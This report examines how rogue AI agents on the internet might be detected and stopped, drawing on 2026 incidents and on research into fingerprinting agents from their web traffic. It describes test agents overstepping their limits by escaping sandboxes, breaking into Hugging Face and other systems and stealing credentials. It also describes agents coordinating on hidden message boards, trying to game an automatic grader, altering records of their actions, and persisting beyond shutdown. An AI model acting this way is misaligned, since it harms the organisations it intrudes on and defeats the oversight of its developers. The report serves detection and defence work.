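# Can Rogue AI Agents on the Internet Be Detected and Stopped?

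## What a rogue agent needs to run, and what it means to stop one

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions on a computer as well as produce text. For example, an agent can open an airline's website and buy a plane ticket, while a chatbot can only describe how to do it. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, stresses how far removed an agent's actions can be from the person who started it. The person states a goal, the agent generates the steps and revises them as results come in, and the instruction may be hours old by the time the agent takes a particular action.

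A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts online against the law or against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Some are human-run, as when a criminal picks a victim and sets the agent to work. Others are AI-run, meaning no person directed them to do what they are doing. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both kinds need a model, computers to run it on and a network connection, all of which someone owns. Whether anyone can stop a rogue agent depends largely on who the owners are and whether they know what is running on their property.

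### Model, harness, tools and credentials

The model is a file of numbers called weights. Running it is called inference, and it takes computing power every time. The model only takes in text and produces text. The rest of the agent is the harness, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, a program on the user's machine, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the folder it is working in and the user's request. It sends the prompt to a server that runs the model. The server converts the text into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), the model produces more tokens, and the server returns them as text. If that text is an answer for the user, the loop ends. If it is a request for a tool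 call, such as listing the files in a folder, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back. One user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The harness has to send everything with each call because the model keeps no memory between calls, as Newport explains in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*. When the history grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a condensed version. The most useful fact for anyone trying to stop an agent is that it needs inference at every step. If the server stops responding, the agent halts mid-task. The harness still has the transcript, though, and could resume the work if another model responded.

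An agent can act only through its tools. According to the programmer Simon Willison, most coding agents have a dozen or more, and the most powerful are those that run commands or code, since they let the agent do almost anything a computer can do. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, attributes an agent's safety to its harness, because the harness holds the list of tools, the rules on which actions need a human's approval, and the limits on time and money. That is good advice for someone building an agent but less help to an outsider facing a criminal's agent, because the criminal wrote or deleted those rules.

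Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems. An agent that uses a company's model presents one with every request, so the company can identify the customer and cut off their access. An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant it to have. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a login problem in April 2026. The agent found a token for the firm's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the firm's live database.

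### One request, and who could block it

Suppose an agent needs a page from a website, and its harness runs on a rented server. The harness sends a prompt to a model provider, a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it. The model responds with a request to fetch the page. The harness sends that request out from the rented server, which belongs to a compute provider, such as a cloud company. The request crosses one or more operators' networks to reach the website, which returns the page. The harness adds the page to the prompt and sends it to the model provider, and the loop repeats.

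| Party | What it can observe | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The full prompt at every step, with the results of earlier tool calls, and the customer's key | Refuse a request, revoke the key, close the account |
| Compute provider | Who pays for the server, how hard it works, how much traffic it sends | Suspend the server or the customer |
| Network operator | Which addresses exchange data, when and how much; encryption normally hides the content | Block or redirect the traffic |
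| Website | The request, the address it came from, the visitor's behaviour over time | Refuse the visitor, slow it down, demand a login |

The people who know that a visit is unwelcome are not the ones who can stop the agent. A website's staff may be certain that they don't want a visitor but not know whose it is. The model provider has the customer's account and the agent's whole transcript, but it has a great many others too, and a transcript of someone testing their own server can look much like one of someone attacking another person's. Some providers also keep less data than they could. Bolin notes that OpenAI offers certain customers "zero data retention", under which it does not store their data, so there are fewer records to examine after an incident.

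Some tools run on the model provider's servers, as web search in Codex can, so their requests reach the website from the provider's network rather than from the customer's machine.

### Three places where the model can run

Most agents in ordinary use depend on a model provider's service. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A handful of companies can therefore shut these products down. However, the index covers prominent commercial products, so it doesn't show what criminals choose.

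The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that in the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents reached the open internet while their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so someone could have stopped them as a last resort by unplugging the right machine. OpenAI could have done this at any point during the intrusion, which went ahead because no human at the company knew about it.

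A developer cannot shut down an agent that runs on an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download and run without the developer's involvement. A person can rent computers, load the model and connect it to a harness, and then only that person and the compute provider can turn the agent off. Defenders would be in the same position if someone stole a developer's weights. In Ortutay's *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes an agent that arranges its own move to outside hardware, where "there's no one to turn you off". That is a little too strong, because the hardware still has an owner who can cut the power. Aguirre's scenario depends on the agent paying for its own computing or on the people who pay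 not knowing it is there.

A rogue agent can also run on a computer its operator owns. Willison ran OpenAI's Codex harness with gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight model, on his own desktop machine. A setup like that involves no model provider or compute provider, so it is up to the owner to switch it off. If the owner is the criminal, someone else has to find the house where the computer is running to stop the agent.

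A rogue agent is hardest to remove from hijacked machines. Their owners could switch them off but do not know that they should, and there may be thousands of owners. Network operators can disconnect some of the machines, and police and courts can pursue whoever controls them. The size of the best models helps the defender. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the current top models need massive data centres and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. This is true of the largest models but not of smaller ones such as the model on Willison's desk, so a network of ordinary hijacked devices could more plausibly run a weak agent than a strong one.

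In all of these cases, the harness can run on a different machine from the model. It needs so little computing power that a laptop is enough, and shutting down the harness's machine does not affect the model.

### A person behind the agent, or none

*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that hackers used Anthropic's AI in a 2025 cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies, and that Anthropic judged the hackers very likely to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. By contrast, *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) describes an August 2026 case in Australia in which a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class and the assistant hacked to get him in. Someone else lost a place on the waiting list, according to Furze's *Rogue AI*.

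A defender has different options in the two cases. A government can sanction or deter the state hackers, or arrest them if they travel. But they will hide, and unlike the man in Australia, they have every reason to open another account when one is closed. When an agent is AI-run, there is usually a user or developer who would want it stopped as much as the victim does, and the quickest remedy is to call them. Threats of prosecution don't affect the software, but they may make its owners more careful next time.

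Often a defender cannot tell at the outset which kind of agent it is facing. An agent directed by a thief may produce traffic like that of one that has overshot a harmless request, and some cases fall in between, such as when a user sets a reckless goal and then does not monitor the agent. It is worse if an AI is running the agent and there is no responsible person to contact. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

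### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Many researchers dislike the word "rogue" for AI-run cases. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where companies test such systems. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls the term an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines. Newport compares the companies to someone who straps a weed trimmer to a dog, and says nobody would conclude that the dog had gone rogue if it jumped the fence and wrecked the neighbours' cars.

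The complaint about language is also about blame. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of autonomy lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful its models are. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, also attributed the Hugging Face break-in to negligence. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

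Writers who still use the word "rogue" mostly mean that an AI acted without permission. The Foundation for American Innovation says the OpenAI agents had "gone rogue" because they acted without any human's knowledge or approval, and Veiga says the phrase means going beyond the assigned task. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, agrees with the critics that the models were still trying to maximise their score on OpenAI's test, but objects to people taking comfort from that. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose makers gave it the goal of making paperclips destroys everything else in the process. By the critics' usage, that AI did not go rogue either, because it never abandoned its goal.

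The two sides disagree more about what the word "rogue" is for than about what happened. Misra is right about the goal but less convincing about the target, since nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agent's motives, if it has any, matter little to the victim of an intrusion. It matters a good deal whether someone responsible for the agent wants it stopped, and a definition based on authorisation captures that. Such a definition can also accommodate the critics' best point, which is that in the AI-run cases described here a company or user had supplied the tools and left the agent to run, and so is the one to contact.

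### What "detect" and "stop" mean

Detection starts with noticing that something is wrong, such as a login at an odd hour or a server sending out data it shouldn't. Ordinary security teams do this every day without any theory about AI. Recognising an AI agent takes a further step, which is to establish that the visitor is a model running in a loop rather than a person or a simple script. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agent products in their index do not, by default, disclose to outsiders that they are AI.

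Attribution means establishing which person, company or system is behind the activity. Tang and Saadé expect agents to make this harder, because a long-running agent that works across many systems may not correspond to any one human operator. They want records that trace each agent's actions and the authority it acted under. Such records would help most with agents whose operators are willing to keep them.

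How much a defender needs to know about an agent depends on the remedy. A website can turn away a visitor without knowing what it is, but a model provider has to know which account to close, and a prosecutor has to know whom to charge. Mistakes also do more harm when the remedy is more drastic. A shop that mistakes a customer for an agent loses a sale, while a cloud company that makes the same mistake may take somebody's entire business offline.

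"Stopping" an agent can mean ending one session or ending every copy. Ending one session is easy for whoever controls any part of the loop. The harness can hit a limit on time or spending, the provider can refuse the next request, or someone can switch off the machine. Ending every copy is harder because one model can serve any number of harnesses at once. About 700 agents worked together on the Hugging Face attack, according to an account by Ajeya Cotra of METR that Techdirt quotes. They all ran on OpenAI's models, so one company could have ended them together. If they had been copies of an open-weight model on machines rented from many firms, each firm would have had to act.

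To stop an agent from coming back, defenders have to remove whatever allowed it to start. A developer whose own test went wrong can fix the test. But a determined criminal whose account is closed can open another, and nobody can recall open weights from the people who have downloaded them. Thickstun describes the bad case as a model that defenders shut down in one place while it keeps "popping up over in Russia", out of their reach. In early 2026, METR examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to see how close they were to that kind of persistence. It concluded that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

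## How the agents of 2026 were noticed, and how long it took

Enough is known about three sets of incidents in 2026 to tell who noticed the agents, what gave them away and how long it took. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. Another group of agents, apparently also OpenAI's, left thousands of messages on a German wiki in May and June. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests, the earliest in April. All of these agents were AI-run, since nobody had told them to attack or use those outside systems.

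### How Hugging Face caught the intruder

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, inside a sandbox with no intended route to the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents reached the internet anyway on 8 July and began looking on Hugging Face for material related to the test. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the intrusion in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company counts about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

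For the first two days the agents were outside Hugging Face's production systems. They took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public, and used it as a base. OpenAI dates the first leak of data from a Hugging Face production machine to 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and the first command an agent ran on one to 16:07 the same day. The agents' last action came about 58 hours after the leak, so Hugging Face had less than the full four and a half days to catch them. But the agents were busy that weekend, and took 7,677 of their actions on Saturday alone, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT services firm.

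Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that the company uses a language model to sort through signals from its security tools. Most of these signals are noise, but the company discovered the intrusion when the system connected several of them. The post dates the discovery to "earlier this week", which most likely means Monday 13 July. According to noze, the agents' last action was on that Monday, after the security team had cut their network access.

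Most of the delay came before people got involved, and they responded quickly once they did. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's tools picked up signs of the attack while it was going on, but the alarms did not get a high enough priority and nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face's announced fixes include an alarm that reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay. The agents' traffic was also hard to spot because it ran through popular public websites, including Hugging Face itself, rather than through addresses with a bad reputation.

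Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. While fighting off the intrusion, its staff had retrieved some of the agents' logs from the machine they used as a base. The staff used language models to analyze these logs and matched the results against the company's records. The models reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The models also helped decode material the agents had scrambled, which mattered because a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

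The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused much of this work, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers' filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so it did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready in advance. This is sensible advice for investigations, but it would not have helped Hugging Face discover the attack sooner, because the models' refusals came after the discovery.

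By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it. As evidence, it cited many thousands of actions spread across many short-lived sandboxes, and a harness that looked like one built for security research. It did not know whose agents they were, or whether they used a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model with no safeguards. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

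In hindsight, the evidence held two strong clues. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym, an unlikely target for a thief. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server, which Hugging Face reported to OpenAI on 20 July.

### The alarms at OpenAI

OpenAI had more warning than the victim of the July intrusion. The agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and they had been misusing that server since the spring. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using it as an improvised message board, and also saw unauthorized internet access. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first wrote data to Hugging Face on 26 May, through someone else's account. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

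On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for services that respond on a network. Responders correctly traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to leave messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later the agents overloaded the server and it went down. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July. OpenAI let the security tests resume on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

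So the tools had worked on both occasions, and people had read the alarms, but they had no reason to treat the agents themselves as the problem. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board at the time, or understand why coordination between agents mattered. It has since widened its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and it says the current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, however, and on 27 June it allowed a run to continue despite an alarm and a correct diagnosis.

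The alarm that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July, when the monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts tied to the package server. The activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and came from agents in later tests, which were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 secrets from a company store, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. One agent solved the test problem three minutes before the shutdown began.

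Five and a half hours is a long time for a company that owns every machine involved. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported the related research models shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it had to shut down another version that it had missed.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion there had affected OpenAI's data. It still did not know on 19 July that its own agents had carried out the attack. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a third party's account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the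 intruder had used them.

The source was identified a week after the intrusion ended, when two investigations found the same stolen credentials. That depended on OpenAI being willing to ask for the credentials to be cancelled. A criminal would not have asked, and Hugging Face might still be looking for the culprit.

### Where the two companies' accounts differ

The two accounts agree on the outline but differ by several hours on when the agents took control of the Modal customer's machine. OpenAI's account is that agents first ran code there at 08:30 on 9 July and had full control at 11:34. Hugging Face's timeline, as reported by noze, shows commands running there with full control at 04:01. Hugging Face worked from logs it recovered from that machine, which may explain the gap. Willison, working from a talk OpenAI gave in August, dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July, while OpenAI's report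 dates it to 17 July.

Hugging Face also writes mostly about a single agent, whereas OpenAI describes a collective. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they counted 1,200 agents on the message board, more than half of which joined the attack. Agents that share credentials, tools and a base can look like one intruder to the victim, so a defender who seems to have blocked the only agent may have blocked one of hundreds.

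The companies emphasize different parts of the damage. Hugging Face focuses on its customers, and found that the agents had read the five datasets and some records of search queries but had not tampered with public models or datasets. OpenAI covers more of Hugging Face's internal systems, reporting that agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's private network and staff messaging. Both accounts can be true, but anyone who read only the first disclosure, which Hugging Face wrote while still assessing the damage, would have thought the damage was milder, because it described a "limited set of internal datasets" and "several credentials".

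Hugging Face probably misread the agents' motive. It inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI also describes agents looking for solutions to cheat with. But METR and Redwood, who had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning, told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers by then. In their account, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers. This account is more likely to be right because it draws on the models' reasoning, while a victim can establish what an intruder took but has to guess why.

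OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July fall outside that window, so OpenAI is the only public source for what its staff saw on those days and why they decided as they did.

### Eighteen thousand posts on a German wiki

On 4 September, the researcher Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents described themselves as OpenAI's. They were working on timed tasks that required looking things up on the web, and they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet.

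The earliest trace the researchers found is an attempt on 11 May to edit a public wiki other than DSE wiki. The agents first succeeded in writing to DSE wiki on 24 May, when they began posting lists of links useful for their tasks. On 16 June the number of posts jumped. The agents started to address messages to each other, pool their answers and share ways around the limits of their sandbox.

The site's administrator was the first person known to have reacted, and was deleting the agents' pages by 19 June. An administrator can do that without knowing what wrote the pages. The deletions did little to stop the agents. One worked out the order in which the pages were being deleted and made a backup that would be among the last removed, and others were still posting the next day.

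The wiki's records allowed the researchers to trace all this months later. The site stores every edit longer than 64 characters, so they could restore most of the deleted pages from the edit history. Some pages are permanently lost because the agents used several sites, and each keeps its records differently. The researchers published a copy of the restored pages with personal details removed, so that others could check their interpretation. DSE wiki also publishes its visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, which often reveal which company a connection belongs to.

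Those addresses are the main reason the researchers think OpenAI already knew. Addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents had posted on 26 of the 30 days before 22 June, when they stopped abruptly. They returned only on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, accounting for 30 per cent of all the activity the researchers attribute to people at the company.

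It is hard to think why so many people at OpenAI would look at a nearly abandoned German wiki in the same week unless they had heard about the posts. The evidence that OpenAI also stopped the agents is weaker, because it rests on timing. The agents may have stopped because a batch of tests finished, and the researchers call an intervention only likely. The staff visits also don't show that the company as a whole knew about the agents. In early July, OpenAI's incident leaders were unaware of the message board on their own package server, although another team had found it in May.

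The attribution to OpenAI is also less certain than in the Hugging Face case, because anyone can write a post and sign it as an OpenAI agent. The visits make a hoax unlikely, but the researchers could see only what the agents had posted, not their reasoning, and could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. They believe these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

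If the researchers are right, dozens of people at OpenAI looked at the wiki on 26 June, the day before its on-call staff advised against stopping a different run in which agents were leaving each other messages. The reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August do not explicitly mention the wiki. The public learned about it from outsiders, 75 days after the first visit from an OpenAI address.

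### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. This prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own security tests two days later, looking for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had broken into real systems. Those systems belonged to three organisations.

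Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information, and they treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third. The models had used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, which don't distinguish an AI agent from any other intruder. In the most serious case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and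 carried on. Anthropic had that reasoning on file, but nobody had read it.

An automatic defence did catch part of another attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package. One was a scanner at a security company that checks new packages for malware, and the model used credentials stolen from the scanner to get further into the company's systems. Removing the package stopped it from spreading, but did not lead anyone back to Anthropic or alert the company whose credentials had already been stolen.

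In the third intrusion, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the system was real and stopped, without any defender intervening. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

The earliest of these intrusions happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting to search. The delay came from not looking, and Anthropic concedes that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search later found four cases in all, every one in tests built by the same partner. A search for models that got online when they shouldn't have would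 still miss a model that has permission to browse and misuses it.

Anthropic has since tried to detect such behaviour as it happens. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) that checks for models aggressively probing their test environment or unexpectedly getting online. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

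### How long each step took

The day counts in this table run from the first action.

| Incident | First action | Notice | Attribution | End | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 9 July; inside production systems from 11 July | About 13 July, by Hugging Face (4 days) | 20 July, by OpenAI with Hugging Face (11 days) | 13 July at Hugging Face; shutdown at OpenAI from 19 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
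| Posts on DSE wiki | 24 May | By 19 June, by the administrator (26 days) | Probably 21 June, by OpenAI (28 days); later by outside researchers | 22 June, apart from two days in July (29 days) | 4 September, by the researchers (103 days) |
| Three intrusions in Anthropic's tests | April, for the earliest | 23–24 July, by Anthropic (about three months) | Same time as notice | Within the individual test runs | 30 July |

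No victim is known to have worked out whose agent it was dealing with before the developer got in touch. Hugging Face came closest, with a large security effort and the agents' own logs, but it still needed OpenAI's call to identify them. Anthropic's notice and attribution coincide in the table because a developer reading its own transcripts already knows whose model it is, while a victim that notices an intruder still has to identify it.

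In every case, evidence was available well before anyone acted on it. Hugging Face had unread or underrated alarms, Anthropic had transcripts that nobody had opened, and DSE wiki had thousands of new pages in public view. Responding sooner would have required a person or program to read this evidence and have the authority to act on it. More sensors would not have helped much in any of these cases.

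The victims' defences ended sessions but left the agents running. Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July, but the agents kept running at OpenAI, and six days later agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The wiki's administrator deleted pages while agents wrote new ones.

Disclosure by one company helped others identify their own incidents. Hugging Face published on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it, which allowed OpenAI to match its own findings to that incident on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found its own intrusions by 24 July. If OpenAI had announced in late June that its test agents were getting onto the internet, Anthropic might have found its intrusions a month sooner, and Hugging Face might have been on its guard.

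Developers did not always notify victims quickly after learning of an intrusion. Anthropic identified its three intrusions on a Friday and notified the organisations on the Monday. Forlini reports that OpenAI added on 28 July, a week after its first disclosure, that its models had broken into four accounts on four different services, and said it would notify the owners directly.

### The cases nobody has counted

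These times probably make detection look faster than it is. The table includes only incidents that someone noticed and published, so it leaves out the slowest cases, which nobody has noticed yet. Two of Anthropic's victims would be missing from it if the company had not searched its own records. Nobody knows how many similar intrusions are in the records of developers that have not searched theirs.

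All of these agents also ran on models that their developers controlled. OpenAI and Anthropic could read the transcripts, and they wanted the problem to end once they understood it. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on rented machines also has the transcripts but doesn't share them. For agents like that, the best available guide is the part of the Hugging Face case before 20 July. The victim noticed an intruder within about two and a half days of the first leak, recognised it as an AI agent and shut it out, but did not know where it had come from.

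Even that may be optimistic, since these agents made little effort to hide from people. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter the record of what they had done, but they were trying to get past the automatic grader, and there was little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. Most of the 17,600 actions also failed, according to Forlini, and each failure could have set off an alarm. An operator who wanted secrecy could tell an agent to go slowly.

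However, the tests ran without the safeguards that normally apply to customers. OpenAI says its production systems would have flagged the activity, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked what its models did. A criminal who uses one of these models through an ordinary account has to get past those safeguards at every step, but one who runs an open-weight model does not.

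## Recognising an AI agent from its traffic and behaviour

Hugging Face recognised its intruder as an AI agent by studying thousands of logged actions. A website trying to recognise an agent during a visit has far less data to study. Several research groups showed in 2026 that this is still possible, and some of their detectors made no mistakes in testing. But most of the tests were small and used only agents that had also been used to develop the detectors, so the detectors will probably make more mistakes on public websites.

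The detectors use fingerprints, which are technical or behavioural traits that identify software without its cooperation. Some are visible before the page loads, while others appear only as the visitor uses the page.

### What a visit reveals

A website first learns the visitor's IP address. Reputation services list addresses that belong to data centres or have a record of abuse. An agent on someone's own laptop shares that person's address, so the address cannot show which of them is visiting. The addresses of agents that run in the cloud vary a good deal. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always arrived from Cloudflare's infrastructure. Browser Use and Skyvern, two products that let a model operate a browser, each came from more than 30 networks, and a reputation service flagged at most 2 per cent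 of their addresses.

The visitor's software then begins the handshake that sets up encryption. It sends an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Different programs send different lists, and a standard tool called JA4 condenses each list into a short code that a website can compare with known codes. ChatGPT Agent had a code that no other tool in the study shared. But an agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome usually has Chrome's code, because Chrome makes the connection. Part of the handshake may also depend on the computer. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that six agents fell into two groups according to which encryption method they preferred, and suggests that this probably reflects the machines that hosted them.

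Every request for a page also carries headers, short lines of text that give details such as the browser's name and version and the user's preferred language. Visitors can put anything in them, so contradictions are stronger evidence than what the headers contain. In tests by Kang and colleagues, 89 per cent of Browser Use's requests contained combinations that no real browser would send. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents' headers openly named "headless" Chrome, which runs without a visible window. Skyvern's headers were close to those of a person's browser.

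Once the page loads, the site can run a small program in the visitor's browser that reads the screen size, fonts, permissions and number of processor cores. Cloud agents tend to run on identical virtual machines, so these values are unusual but constant. For example, ChatGPT Agent always had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 cores, and Skyvern had 32 cores.

Timing helps identify an agent because the agent has to wait for its model. AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, had the longest gaps between actions. Kang and colleagues attribute this to AutoGen calling its model before each action. ChatGPT's agent acted in quick bursts separated by long pauses. People vary so much that timing alone was a poor way to recognise them.

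Finally, the site can record what the visitor does on the page. Some agents fill in a form without pressing a key, because their software inserts the text directly. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents instead moved the mouse and typed one character at a time. One test page had a button that appeared only when the mouse passed over a panel. Of the six agents tested, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it.

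Many of these traits come from the software around the model. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) compared 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome with more than 14,000 sessions by people, and traced the difference to the automation software that passes commands to the browser. A detector may therefore still recognise an agent that runs a new model on the same software. However, it can also mistake an ordinary script for an agent if the script operates the browser in the same way.

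A website can learn much less about an agent that doesn't use a browser. Fayolle and colleagues left general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini out of their tests because these usually fetch pages with simple requests, as a basic download program does. A site can easily tell that such a visit is automated, but not that a language model is behind it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that agents can use nearly all the same means of access as people and ordinary bots, and that scripts can pose as agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran code on its servers, where screen sizes and mouse movements can't help identify an agent.

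### High scores in small tests

Fayolle and colleagues built a set of websites, gave most of them different defences against bots, and sent six agents to visit them in January and February 2026. They also sent simpler automated tools and visited the sites themselves as the human visitors. This produced 1,383 usable visits. They trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the visits, leaving out the most basic download tools, and tested it on the rest.

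Kang and colleagues ran each of six agents 30 times through seven pages with forms, buttons and a quiz. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three traditional web crawlers, which collect pages by following links, each visited the site 30 times. The table shows the share of visits in which each study's classifier correctly identified the visitor as a particular agent, another tool or a person.

| What the classifier used | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
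|---|---|---|
| IP address and network | 60% | Not tested alone |
| Opening handshake | 45% | 77% |
| Request headers | Counted with browser properties | 82% |
| Browser properties | 93% | Not used |
| Timing of requests | Not used | 86% |
| Actions on the page | Not used | 100% |
| All layers together | 99.3% | 100% |

The lower scores come largely from agents that look like each other, or like their owners, at a single layer. In the second study, Gemini was never correctly identified from either the handshake or the headers, because the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents looked almost the same at both. They could be distinguished by their mouse and keyboard behaviour.

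Neither study had much variety in its human data. The human visits in the first came from two Linux computers belonging to the researchers. Several of the agents ran on those same computers, so the classifier could not have relied only on recognising the hardware, but the human data included no visits from ten-year-old phones or office networks. Kang's team had participants use a researcher's laptop to protect their privacy, so the handshake and header data for people came from one machine. When the team removed traits that might identify the machine, the combined score stayed at 100 per cent because of the data on behaviour on the page.

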